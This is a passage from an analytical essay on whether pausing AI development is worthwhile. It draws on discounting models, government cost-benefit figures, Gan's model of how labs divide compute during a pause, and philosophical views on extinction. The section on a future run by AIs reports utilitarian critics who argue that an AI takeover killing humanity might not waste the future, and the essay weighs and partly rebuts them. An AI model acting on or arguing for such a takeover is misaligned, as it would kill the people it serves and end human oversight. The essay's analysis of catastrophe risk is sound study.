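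Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner tolerates a higher risk of immediate extinction, but this depends on θ. When θ is 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent raises the tolerable risk from 45 percent to 88 percent. When θ is 1.5, their table shows the tolerable risk falling from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent. In that case wellbeing has an upper limit, and ordinary growth will bring people close to it anyway. A patient planner therefore has little reason to gamble and loses very little by delaying the economic benefits of AI.

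The exact figures are less reliable than this reasoning. They hold only if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. Even for someone who spends $100,000 a year, subsistence would then be about two dollars a year. If people consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the planner with θ at 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate would accept extinction after about 82 years, or an immediate risk of nearly 9 percent. Growiec and Prettner also warn that estimates of θ come from individuals' choices, which may be a poor guide to the risks humanity should take with its survival.

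They also find that with θ at 1, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the planner would give up 92 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. Even a planner who discounts this heavily would accept such a large cut because, at 30 percent annual growth, it sets consumption back by only a little over eight years.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would pay

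Governments discount the future heavily when they decide how much to spend on saving lives. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments' own methods justify spending far more to prevent catastrophes than they do now, even if future generations do not matter.

Their example is a package of measures for the United States, including pandemic monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people during that decade by 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85 percent. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives.

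US agencies value a life by how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 percent a year, the highest rate federal guidance prescribes. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

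These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a 3 percent discount rate and each life valued at $11.8 million, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost. The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying the package would need to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds like ours.

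As with Lewis's programme, the benefit would be much smaller if the package postponed the catastrophe by only ten years. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley calculate that preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone about a decade from now would save 14.6 billion American life-years. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cautious version of the package is worth $412 billion. A ten-year postponement would give Americans only about 3.2 billion life-years, so this version would be worth about $90 billion, less than a quarter of its cost. With the reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the package would be worth about $450 billion and would just pass the test.

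The footnote discounts the decade before the catastrophe but not the years of life after it. Discounting those years too makes postponement look better. At 7 percent, the next ten years make up a little over half of the value of an average American's remaining life, so if a whole life is worth $7 million, the cautious package would be worth about $350 billion, still not quite enough to cover its cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify paying for delay alone, but only when the delay is fairly cheap or the danger is large.

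The danger from AI may be large enough to justify even a very expensive pause that makes no one permanently safer. Suppose AI would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone ten years from now, and a pause moved that date back by ten years. Americans would gain an expected 320 million life-years. At $100,000 each and with the same 7 percent discount rate, those life-years would be worth about $16 trillion today, more than half of what the US economy produces in a year.

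Any assessment of a pause would have to count the benefits of AI that it delayed. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of goods and cures that would improve and extend their lives, and most of the measures in their package do not hold back useful technology. They say that only a government devoted to the far future would slow down risky technologies by paying researchers to do other work, and that most voters would find this too expensive. This is probably right for technologies that pose very small risks, but it is less obvious for a technology with a 10 percent chance of killing the voters.

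Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as one devoted to the far future, because the best measures for saving lives soon are often also the best for humanity's survival. Postponement is an exception, because a delay can pass a cost-benefit test without making eventual extinction less likely.

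## When the added time might lead to lasting safety

People who hold the total view usually hope that researchers and governments will use a delay to reach lasting safety, after which humanity could survive for a very long time. Even a modest chance of this can make the added years themselves look unimportant by comparison.

### Adding a way out of the danger

With a constant hazard and no way out, the future was worth v/h, and ten years without hazard were worth exactly ten years. Now suppose that the world also has a chance s each year of reaching lasting safety, and that the future from that moment on is worth W. Either a catastrophe or safety will eventually end the dangerous period. It lasts 1/(h + s) years on average and ends in safety with probability s/(h + s), so the value of the future is

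V = (v + sW)/(h + s)

The v in the numerator stands for the years people live through while the danger lasts, and sW stands for their chance of escaping it.

If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent a year, the chance of reaching safety is 0.1 percent a year, and a safe future is worth a million of today's years, then the chance of ever reaching safety is 4.8 percent and the future is worth about 47,700 of today's years. Fewer than 50 of those come from the dangerous period. These numbers, and the results in the table, are illustrative and do not come from any source.

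| During the next ten years | Chance of ever reaching safety | Change in value, in today's years |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4.8% | None |
| Hazard stops, work towards safety continues | 5.7% | +9,500 |
| Hazard stops, work towards safety stops too | 4.8% | +10 |
| Three-quarters of the hazard stops, work continues | 5.5% | +6,900 |
| Three-quarters of the hazard stops, work stops too | 4.5% | −2,300 |
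| No pause, but work goes twice as fast | 5.6% | +8,500 |

The second and third rows describe equally long pauses that remove the same danger, but one is worth almost a thousand times as much as the other because it raises the chance of reaching safety by nearly one percentage point. If only a tenth of the work towards safety continued, that pause would still be worth about 960 years.

A real pause on AI would leave other dangers in place, as in the fourth and fifth rows. When lasting safety is impossible, a partial pause always adds some time and does no harm. When safety is possible, a partial pause does harm if safety work stops, because people spend ten years exposed to the remaining hazard without getting any closer to safety. Doubling the pace of safety work for ten years achieves nearly as much without a pause, as the last row shows, so a pause is not the only option.

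If the work continues during a short pause, each year of the pause gains h times V, or about 950 ordinary years in this example. This is the part of the future's value that a year of hazard would otherwise destroy. If safety is impossible, V is v/h, so the gain is only v, one ordinary year.

So the total view makes the final outcome decisive only when sW is much larger than v, and here it is a thousand times larger. If the safe future were worth only 1,000 of today's years, sW and v would be equal, and the ten-year pause would be worth about 19 years. A pure time preference of 3 percent a year would lower the future's value even more, because at that rate an endless future at today's level is worth only 33 years.

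### Astronomical waste

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a very large W in his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". An advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in settling it means many of those lives never happen. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, compared with nearly all of it in an existential catastrophe. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

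The figure follows from 10 million years being one percent of a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a billion.

This argument does not in itself favour delay, though people often cite it in support of slowing AI. A one-year delay that raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion would be a mistake on the same grounds. Under the argument, the direct harm of waiting and the direct benefit of the added years are both negligible, so only the effect on the probability of a good outcome matters.

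The encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* points out that the term's usual meaning has changed. Bostrom meant the cost of expanding into space later, but writers who cite him now often mean the cost of never expanding, or of expanding badly. Delay always adds some waste in Bostrom's sense, and it avoids waste in the newer sense only if it makes humanity's survival more likely.

### Whether the period of high risk will end

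Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that people who escape the present danger would then be safe for a very long time. Thorstad doubts this assumption, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. A *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward* puts the limits at fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk below 1 percent per century.

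Those limits are much too loose for the stakes to be astronomical. The table extends Thorstad's model, in which each century is worth the same if humanity survives it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century while the perils last, and a policy cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent. The figures are again illustrative.

| High risk lasts | Gain if risk then falls to 1% per century | Gain if risk then falls to one in a million |
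|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2 centuries | 20,000 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 2,700 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| Forever | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

The gain is enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Humanity would be unlikely to survive 50 centuries of high risk. If the later risk were 1 percent per century, the safe period would last only about 100 centuries on average.

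Few quantities rise sharply, fall by a factor of 100,000 and then stay low forever, so there needs to be a specific reason to expect this of existential risk. Humanity's long survival supports the expectation a little, because it shows that the risk per century was low for most of history. If the risk is high now, it has already changed once. But the historical record is equally compatible with a risk that rises and never falls.

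Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Under fairly broad conditions, if a government chose its policies well, the hazard would rise with technology at first and then decline. That is some reason for hope, but actual governments may not choose well, because a country that gives up consumption for safety bears the whole loss while every other country shares the benefit.

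AI is another reason to think the added time might lead to lasting safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single dangerous step. Afterwards the total risk would probably stop growing, either because the catastrophe had happened or because an aligned superintelligence could prevent any other catastrophe. Thorstad does not rule this out, because he directs his criticism at arguments for a time of perils that do not rely on AI. But this is a lot to expect of one technology, since rival governments with obedient superintelligent systems might still destroy each other.

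Someone who doubts all this does not have to dismiss it. If there is only a 1 percent chance that lasting safety is possible on the terms in the first table, and the danger otherwise never ends, a ten-year pause during which safety work continues is worth about 105 of today's years in expectation. That is roughly ten times the value of the added time alone, and 1 percent is not an absurdly small probability. Thorstad's doubts greatly lower the value of the final outcome, but the added years would matter more only if those doubts were close to certainty.

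### Whether a difference made now would last

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether anyone can predictably improve the far future, which he takes to begin about a thousand years from now. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and focuses on attempts to make a persistent difference, which means putting the world in a lasting better state when it would otherwise have remained in a worse one. The value of these attempts depends on how much better that state is, how far people can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would have lasted.

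Extinction ranks very high on the last of these because it is permanent. Lasting safety is harder to guarantee. If a safe world had a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and the ten-year pause in the first example would be worth 19 years instead of 9,500. To be worth a million years at today's level, safety would have to be a thousand times more durable. Nobody has built an institution that reliable, so people who think safety could last that long usually expect AI or space settlements to provide it.

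Tarsney gives several reasons to be pessimistic about prediction. Experts' forecasts of political and economic events are often little better than chance, and they become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. Small differences in a complex system can grow into very large ones. He also knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy at that range.

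This evidence seems less damaging for lasting safety than for most plans to improve the distant future. A government considering a pause has to predict whether ten more years of research would make a safe outcome more likely. It does not have to predict the politics of the year 5000, because the safe outcome would be permanent. But a one-in-a-billion change in the probability of safety is important under Bostrom's exchange rate, and no forecaster could tell whether a change that small was for better or worse.

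Tarsney builds two models to see how much the difficulty matters. In one, humanity settles space, and the resources it can use grow with the cube of time. In the other, it stays on Earth and stops growing. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible empirical views it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

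Suppose we change the earlier example so that the yearly chance of reaching safety is one in a billion, but the safe future is worth 10^15 of today's years. A ten-year pause then has an expected value of about ten million years, though it raises the chance of safety by only one in a hundred million. A person could reasonably refuse to base policy on that without giving up the total view. But the same person should take a rise from 4.8 to 5.7 percent seriously if there were good evidence for it.

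### A future run by AIs

Some utilitarian critics of delay question whether an AI takeover would waste the future. An asteroid that killed everyone would probably leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that replaced humanity might settle the universe themselves. If those AIs were conscious and happy, their lives would count as much as human ones on the total view. These critics conclude that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species that an impartial utilitarian should not have.

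The critics compare a takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. But older generations normally live out their lives and hand the world to children they raised, whereas a takeover would involve killing. The critics accept that a takeover would be a disaster for the people alive at the time.

How much this matters depends on how good the AIs' future would be compared with the safe human one. The table reuses the first example and assumes that all the hazard comes from AI takeover and that safety work continues during the pause.

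| Value of a future run by AIs, compared with a safe human future | Ten-year pause is worth, in today's years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +9,500 |
| Half as much | +4,700 |
| The same | About +10 |
| 1% more | −85 |

If the two futures are equally good, the only value of the pause is the added time, as in the case where safety is impossible. If the AIs' future is even slightly better, the pause does harm, because it makes that future less likely.

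A utilitarian could answer that AIs might not be conscious, might suffer, or might have no interest in creating happy lives. The critics reply that advocates of delay rarely argue for these claims in detail. Many of those advocates also think consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of, which suggests that AIs could be conscious. Other people answer that AIs would probably not care about what humans value, and that humans should judge the future by their own values because they have no others. This position is coherent, but it gives up the impartiality that made the astronomical numbers seem relevant.

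The critics are right that an AI civilisation might be better or worse than ours, but that doesn't mean a utilitarian should be indifferent between them. People who stay in control can still choose to create AI minds later, once they know more about whether such minds can be happy. After a takeover, nobody can undo the result if it turns out to be worthless. Someone who holds the total view therefore has a reason to avoid a takeover for now, though a weaker one than if a future run by AIs were certain to be worthless.

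### When waiting raises the chance of safety

If lasting safety comes from AI, stopping AI also stops that safety from arriving. Waiting may make the eventual launch less dangerous, but people remain exposed to every other danger while they wait. Gan attributes the basic condition for when waiting is worthwhile to Damon Binder and to Bostrom's 2026 paper on people now alive. In Binder's version, only the final outcome counts, so the years before the launch have no value of their own.

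Let p be the chance that a launch would succeed and bring lasting safety. Let b be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something other than the launch destroys humanity first. The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by p. Waiting raises this overall chance as long as p's yearly percentage growth is greater than b. If p is 50 percent and safety research adds one percentage point a year, p is growing by 2 percent a year, so waiting raises the overall chance if b is below 2 percent.

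Suppose instead that research removes a constant fraction of the remaining launch risk each year, at rate r. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to

b/(b + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and research cuts the remaining launch risk by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. Bostrom's rule for people already alive has nearly the same form, with ordinary mortality in place of the background hazard. Ordinary mortality is much higher, so his rule gives a threshold of 19 percent with similar research progress.

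Binder's condition also rules out waiting forever. If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level and only AI can remove it, a catastrophe is certain without a launch, so even a very dangerous launch is better than none. This conclusion no longer follows if people could reach lasting safety some other way.

The numbers in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* are all guesses from 2022. The paper puts the risk from launching superintelligence at that time at 50 percent and assumes that alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would lower this by about one percentage point a year. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so the benefit of a delay would far outweigh the added risk if these were the only dangers of waiting.

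Human technology is a much bigger background danger. Ord's estimates imply roughly 7 percentage points of existential risk over a century from everything other than AI, or about 0.07 points a year. Waiting is still clearly better on these figures. With a launch risk of 50 percent, waiting would break even if research lowered that risk by only about 0.035 points a year. The conclusion therefore holds even if the guess about research progress is much too high, unless the actual progress is negligible.

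Binder's condition leaves out the hazard from existing AI systems, which would continue during a wait. It also assumes that safety progress comes with time, but somebody has to do the research, and that research may need the same computers and models as the research that makes AI more dangerous.

### A month's pause in Gan's model

Gan's model, from autumn 2026, includes both complications. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. A laboratory divides its compute (chips and the data centres that run them) among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety.

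As before, going slower adds state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Safety knowledge lowers both kinds and still applies to later models, so a month of research can reduce every future hazard.

A short pause has two effects per month. If m is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model, the value of a month is

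mA − w

At the start of the period, the cumulative hazard A is 1.386, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research reduces later hazard at a rate of about 0.086 a month, and the early models are nearly harmless, with a w of 0.00235. Pausing therefore initially reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117 a month. A one-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent, and a twelve-month pause would lower it to 40 percent.

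The value of a month then declines, and after month 15.9 of an 18-month period it is negative. By then the current model is dangerous enough that waiting costs more than research can save, and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. Three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. The date depends on what the laboratory does with its compute during the pause:

| Use of compute during the pause | Pausing stops helping after |
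|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | Month 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the compute from capability research | Month 16.7 |

These results come from a scenario, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan took the main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 percent, from the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who also judged that a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk would cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan modeled the regime as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research must be to produce the 40 percent. The figure of 0.117 is therefore the forecasters' judgment expressed as a monthly rate, and is not evidence that they were right.

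Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, a one-month pause at the start would lower it to about 9.2 percent. On the total view, that would still be a very large gain if the safe future were worth a million years. The month after which pausing does harm would not change, because a lower risk reduces the benefit and the harm of waiting in the same proportion.

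The results depend more on whether safety research works at all. If it produces no knowledge, a permanent limit on capability research raises the risk, because the laboratory spends longer at every dangerous level. One such limit, which delays the end of the period by a year, adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk. Making researchers use AI models that are 21 months out of date adds 16.8 points, because it slows development most when the models are most dangerous.

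A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when research achieves nothing. The laboratory's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. The pause could instead raise the risk if moving faster made each step more dangerous, which is the usual worry about a hardware overhang.

### Learning first and building later

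In Gan's most striking comparison, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under a policy that delays development by a year. Under this policy, the laboratory stops building stronger models for that year and gives all its compute to safety research. It then follows its original development plan, twelve months late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the laboratory's capacity instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had.

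The 75 percent figure applies if research is as productive as Gan inferred from the forecasters. The 8 percent figure applies if research is only 69 percent as productive, the lowest level at which the policy keeps the monthly hazard under Gan's chosen ceiling. At the inferred productivity, the policy leaves a risk of 2 percent, so within the model, comparing 75 percent with 8 percent understates the policy's benefit. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan inferred, no policy can stay under the ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule.

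The policy works so well partly because knowledge gained from early models fully protects people from later ones. Gan also considers a case in which half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, and safety research becomes three times as productive on the most capable models. In that case, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the catastrophe risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45, a small gain for leaving the earlier months unprotected. In practice, a government would also have to recognise month 9 without knowing how long the full period would last.

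Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan accounts for rivals only by limiting how long the delay can last. The forecasters thought a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so a longer pause could let a less careful rival take the lead.

The main scenario also assumes lasting safety. It stops counting hazard once AI outperforms top experts, on the reasoning that a system still under human control at that point could help make its successors safe. If danger continued after month 18, safety knowledge gained late in the period would keep protecting people while the danger lasted. A pause in month 16, which does harm in the main scenario, could then be worthwhile.

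## Whether it matters when humanity ends

Estimates of the value of delay have so far been based on either the years people would live or the chance of a vast, safe future. Some philosophers think neither explains why the end of humanity would be bad, and a few doubt that its date matters except to people alive around that time.

Handfield points out in *A good exit* that no policy can give humanity an endless future, because the stars will eventually go out and too little energy will remain for anything to live on. Strictly speaking, then, even the most successful safety policy only postpones extinction.

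### An argument that the date does not matter

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that when humanity ends is unimportant from an impersonal point of view. The last people will suffer a particular misfortune, because nobody will carry on what they cared about, but some generation has to suffer it. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman writes that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens.

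Lenman also rejects the comparison between early human extinction and a person dying young. A human life has a childhood and an old age, but he thinks history has no such pattern. The present will look like humanity's childhood if people survive for countless millennia, and like its old age if they disappear tomorrow.

In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will end at some time, whatever anyone does.
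2. Whenever it ends, the last generations will suffer the misfortune of having no successors.
3. Impersonally, this misfortune is equally bad whoever suffers it.
4. Nothing else that matters impersonally depends on how long humanity lasts.
5. So, impersonally, it doesn't matter whether humanity ends sooner or later.

Step 4 is false on the total view, because a longer history will probably contain more good lives, though length has no value in itself on that view. Handfield compares a human population the size of New York's that dies out fairly soon with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. A population of 8 million that lasts 1,000 years has as many life-years as a population of 200,000 that lasts 40,000 years. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history if the lives in them are equally good, and someone who holds the total view would agree.

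Step 1 contributes less than it seems to. Everyone dies eventually, but dying at 30 is still usually worse than dying at 80, because the person loses fifty good years. Lenman needs to add that humanity is not a person who can lose good years, and that the people who would have lived in those years lose nothing by never existing. This position is coherent, but its implications are uncomfortable. Fanciullo (2024) observes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that if humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost all the good in everyone's life since. A defender of step 4 has to say that this loss would not have been impersonally worse.

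Lenman also thinks it is wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they will suffer. So if the lives in the added years were bad enough, the date of extinction would matter. To keep step 4 for ordinary lives, he needs a version of the asymmetry between good and bad lives, and he must then deal with its difficulties.

There is a gap at step 3 too, and a person can see it without accepting the total view. Handfield notes that a later end is better for the people who would otherwise have been last. It is not worse for the people who become the last generation in their place, because they would not otherwise have existed. He writes the wellbeing of generation i, in a history of n generations, as

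w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where p_i stands for the goods a generation produces and enjoys itself, and s_i(n) for the goods it gains when later generations continue its projects.

Suppose each generation gains 3 units from having one generation after it, 2 more from a second, 1 more from a third, and nothing from any others. The last generation then misses out on 6 units, the one before it 3, and the one before that 1. The total shortfall is 10 units whenever the end comes, and in that sense Lenman is right. But each extra generation also gives a total of 6 units to the three before it, so the total benefit keeps growing. The conclusion that the date doesn't matter therefore follows only if we ignore these benefits. Someone who counts them will want the end to come later.

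For people alive today, the gain in this example stops after three more generations. This fits Lenman's explanation of why people care about extinction, which is that they want successors for much the same reasons that they want children. He thinks this is a reasonable personal concern even if the universe is no better for it. The concern is a much stronger reason for a delay of several generations than for a delay of ten years, during which the present generation would hardly have any successors.

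### What people lose if nobody comes after them

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we depend on later people more than this suggests. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Neither disaster would shorten the reader's life, but Scheffler expects that people would lose confidence in much of what they do, from medical research to ordinary pleasures.

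Yet people stay calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die. Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in Boston Review, thinks this goes too far. We couldn't value anything if the Big Bang hadn't happened, he argues, but the Big Bang doesn't matter more to us than our families do. He adds that Scheffler relies on his own predicted reactions, and that other people might react differently.

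Scheffler makes two claims that have different implications when the public does not know the date of the catastrophe. The first, a psychological claim, is that things matter to us only if we believe that humanity will continue. The second is that we have good reason to value them only if humanity really will continue. He supports the second claim by imagining a being that could either restore humanity's future or give everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in it. Few people would think the drug just as good. If he is right, a government that hid the coming catastrophe would protect people's motivation but not the value of what they were doing.

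Suppose instead that everyone knows the catastrophe will come in 2036, and a pause moves it to 2046. Most people would live ten years longer, but they would still expect to die with their children. A scientist whose work needs another thirty years would still never finish it. On Scheffler's view, a short postponement does little to restore what the prospect of extinction takes away. A postponement of two centuries would restore most of it, because people could expect successors for several generations.

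This is almost the opposite of the result from counting the life-years of people now alive, where the first few decades of delay were worth the most. But Scheffler's reason for delay also weakens as the end gets further away. Johnston recalls the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, and would be much less so if it were six months away. Few people would find their lives more worthwhile on hearing that humanity had 20,000 years left instead of 10,000.

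Under a constant hazard, nobody knows when the catastrophe will happen. With the 2 percent annual hazard used earlier, a ten-year pause raises the chance that humanity survives another century from 13.5 to 16.5 percent. That somewhat improves the prospects of long projects, but it would hardly change how anyone felt about them.

Johnston also raises the possibility that the human future is a Ponzi scheme, in which the value of each generation's lives depends on the next. If the last generation's lives lacked value because nobody followed them, they could not support the value of the lives before them, and so on back to the present. Postponing the end by any finite time would then not help. Handfield avoids this by assuming that our projects need successors only for a substantial but finite time. This seems right, because developing a vaccine that protects people for two hundred years is worthwhile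 even if humanity ends the year after.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a culture might be. He thinks humanity is special because of its capacity for language, rational thought, morality, art and a sense of its own history. On his view, the right response to this value is to want humanity to survive and flourish, not to want as many people as possible. This lets Frick explain why it would be worse for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a long history. The total view treats the two outcomes as equally good.

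In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton gives another reason to look beyond total happiness. He notes that a dystopia with enough people might contain more net happiness than a utopia. Many people would still think that losing the utopia would be terrible and that losing the dystopia would not matter much.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that Frick can separate humanity from the number of people so neatly. We can protect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but people die, so preserving humanity requires new people, just as preserving a forest requires new trees. Frick therefore needs some account of how many people are enough, though the comparison doesn't refute him, since preserving a forest doesn't require covering the whole world with trees.

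Finneron-Burns also asks what has to survive. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves too few people to ever rebuild. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. *Homo sapiens* survives in both cases, but most people would think that much of what they valued in humanity had gone. If abilities and achievements are what matter, humanity in that sense might even continue without any humans. On that view, ten added years in which people gradually stopped thinking for themselves would also be worth less than ten years in which they did not.

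Final value does give a reason for postponement. A museum that can protect a painting from fire for only ten years should still do so, and after ten years it will have just as much reason to protect the painting again. Handfield describes a similar attitude in the work of G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep particular valuable things even when something better could replace them. For Cohen, this reason does not depend on how long a thing has existed or will last. So the reason to protect humanity doesn't weaken as the delay continues, but it gives no obvious way to measure how much better a hundred years of delay is than ten.

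Its strength is harder to judge. Handfield imagines that a meteorite will kill everyone, and that someone could preserve the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for a while longer, but that doing so would mean one painful kick in the shins. He thinks avoiding the kick matters more. But in his example nobody would be left to look at the paintings, whereas if a catastrophe were postponed, people would still be alive to enjoy what humanity has made.

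Fanciullo argues that only the welfare of future lives gives us reason to prevent extinction. He starts with a future in which every life is barely worth living, which presumably everyone would prefer to extinction, and changes the lives one at a time until every life is barely *not* worth living. If only welfare counts, the future becomes worse than extinction as soon as the bad in these lives outweighs the good. But if humanity has value of its own, some futures must be better than extinction even though the bad in them outweighs the good. Fanciullo finds this implausible. One could reply that humanity has value only while life is good on balance, but he thinks this limit would be arbitrary.

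His argument shows that defenders of final value still have to say how much weight it has, but not that it has none. People often give up some welfare to preserve something they value, and it would not be absurd to give up a little to preserve humanity. A later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), argues that treating humanity's value as conditional rather than outright has advantages but still faces a challenge. The dispute hardly affects a ten-year pause during which most lives remain good, because welfare and final value both favour the delay.

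Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it prevents people from being born, ends civilisation, causes pain and death, and causes psychological trauma. Postponement delays the first three but could make the fourth worse, because people told of a catastrophe ten years ahead could spend those years in fear, while a sudden one might leave no time for it.

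Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes equivalence views from further-loss views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, so someone who holds it would judge a delay mainly by the pain, fear and early death that the delay puts off or adds. On a further-loss view, such as Frick's, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad.

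### Whether delay lets people finish what they started

People might also want humanity to continue so that it can finish what it has started. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett rejected the idea that we should create people for the sake of their happiness, but he still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this into an argument about projects that take many generations.

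Knutzen's main example is science, which can make progress toward its goal of systematically understanding nature. He compares it to a relay race so long that the early runners die before the finish but still share in the achievement if their team wins. Art is different, he suggests, because there is no point at which it would be complete, though it may be good for people to keep making it.

In Knutzen's view, moral goals such as ending hunger are reasons to treat people well if humanity continues, but not reasons to keep humanity going. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to continue, even if the discovery made nobody happier.

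On this view, a delay is worth most if it allows people to finish something important. Ten years might be enough to finish a particular experiment or proof, but not science as a whole. A ten-year delay still has some value for a project that needs sixty more years, because Knutzen counts progress as well as completion. Once people have finished all their worthwhile projects, this reason for delay disappears. Knutzen accepts this limit because he offers the argument as only part of the explanation of why extinction would be bad.

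The same argument can also count against delaying an AI catastrophe. Knutzen describes a choice between a long future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. He thinks the shorter future could be more meaningful even with less total wellbeing. If advanced AI would help people answer the great scientific questions before it destroyed humanity, pausing its development might give people more time but leave them with fewer answers. How much this matters depends partly on whether a discovery made by machines would count as humanity's achievement.

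Handfield considers a related idea, that what matters is the highest point civilisation reaches. On this view, more time gives people more chances to surpass their best work, but it adds nothing once they have stopped improving. Extra time could even make humanity's history worse if it brought a decline. Handfield cites Thomas Hurka's suggestion that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last, much weaker fights. But it's hard to believe that anyone should die sooner to spare humanity a similar decline.

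### Average views and critical levels

On an average view, an outcome is better if the average person who ever lives has a better life. Postponing a catastrophe can raise the average by giving existing people longer lives, as well as by adding new people whose lives are better than average. People often overlook the first effect and infer that delay helps only if later lives are better than average.

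On the earlier estimates, a ten-year delay gives people now alive 80 billion life-years, and the 1.33 billion children born during it live 6.5 billion. Suppose every life-year is equally good, and let A be the number of good years in the average life up to now. The delay raises the average if

80 + 6.5 > 1.33 × A

which is true whenever A is below about 65. Most people in history died much younger than that, so the delay almost certainly raises the average, even though the children born during it die very young.

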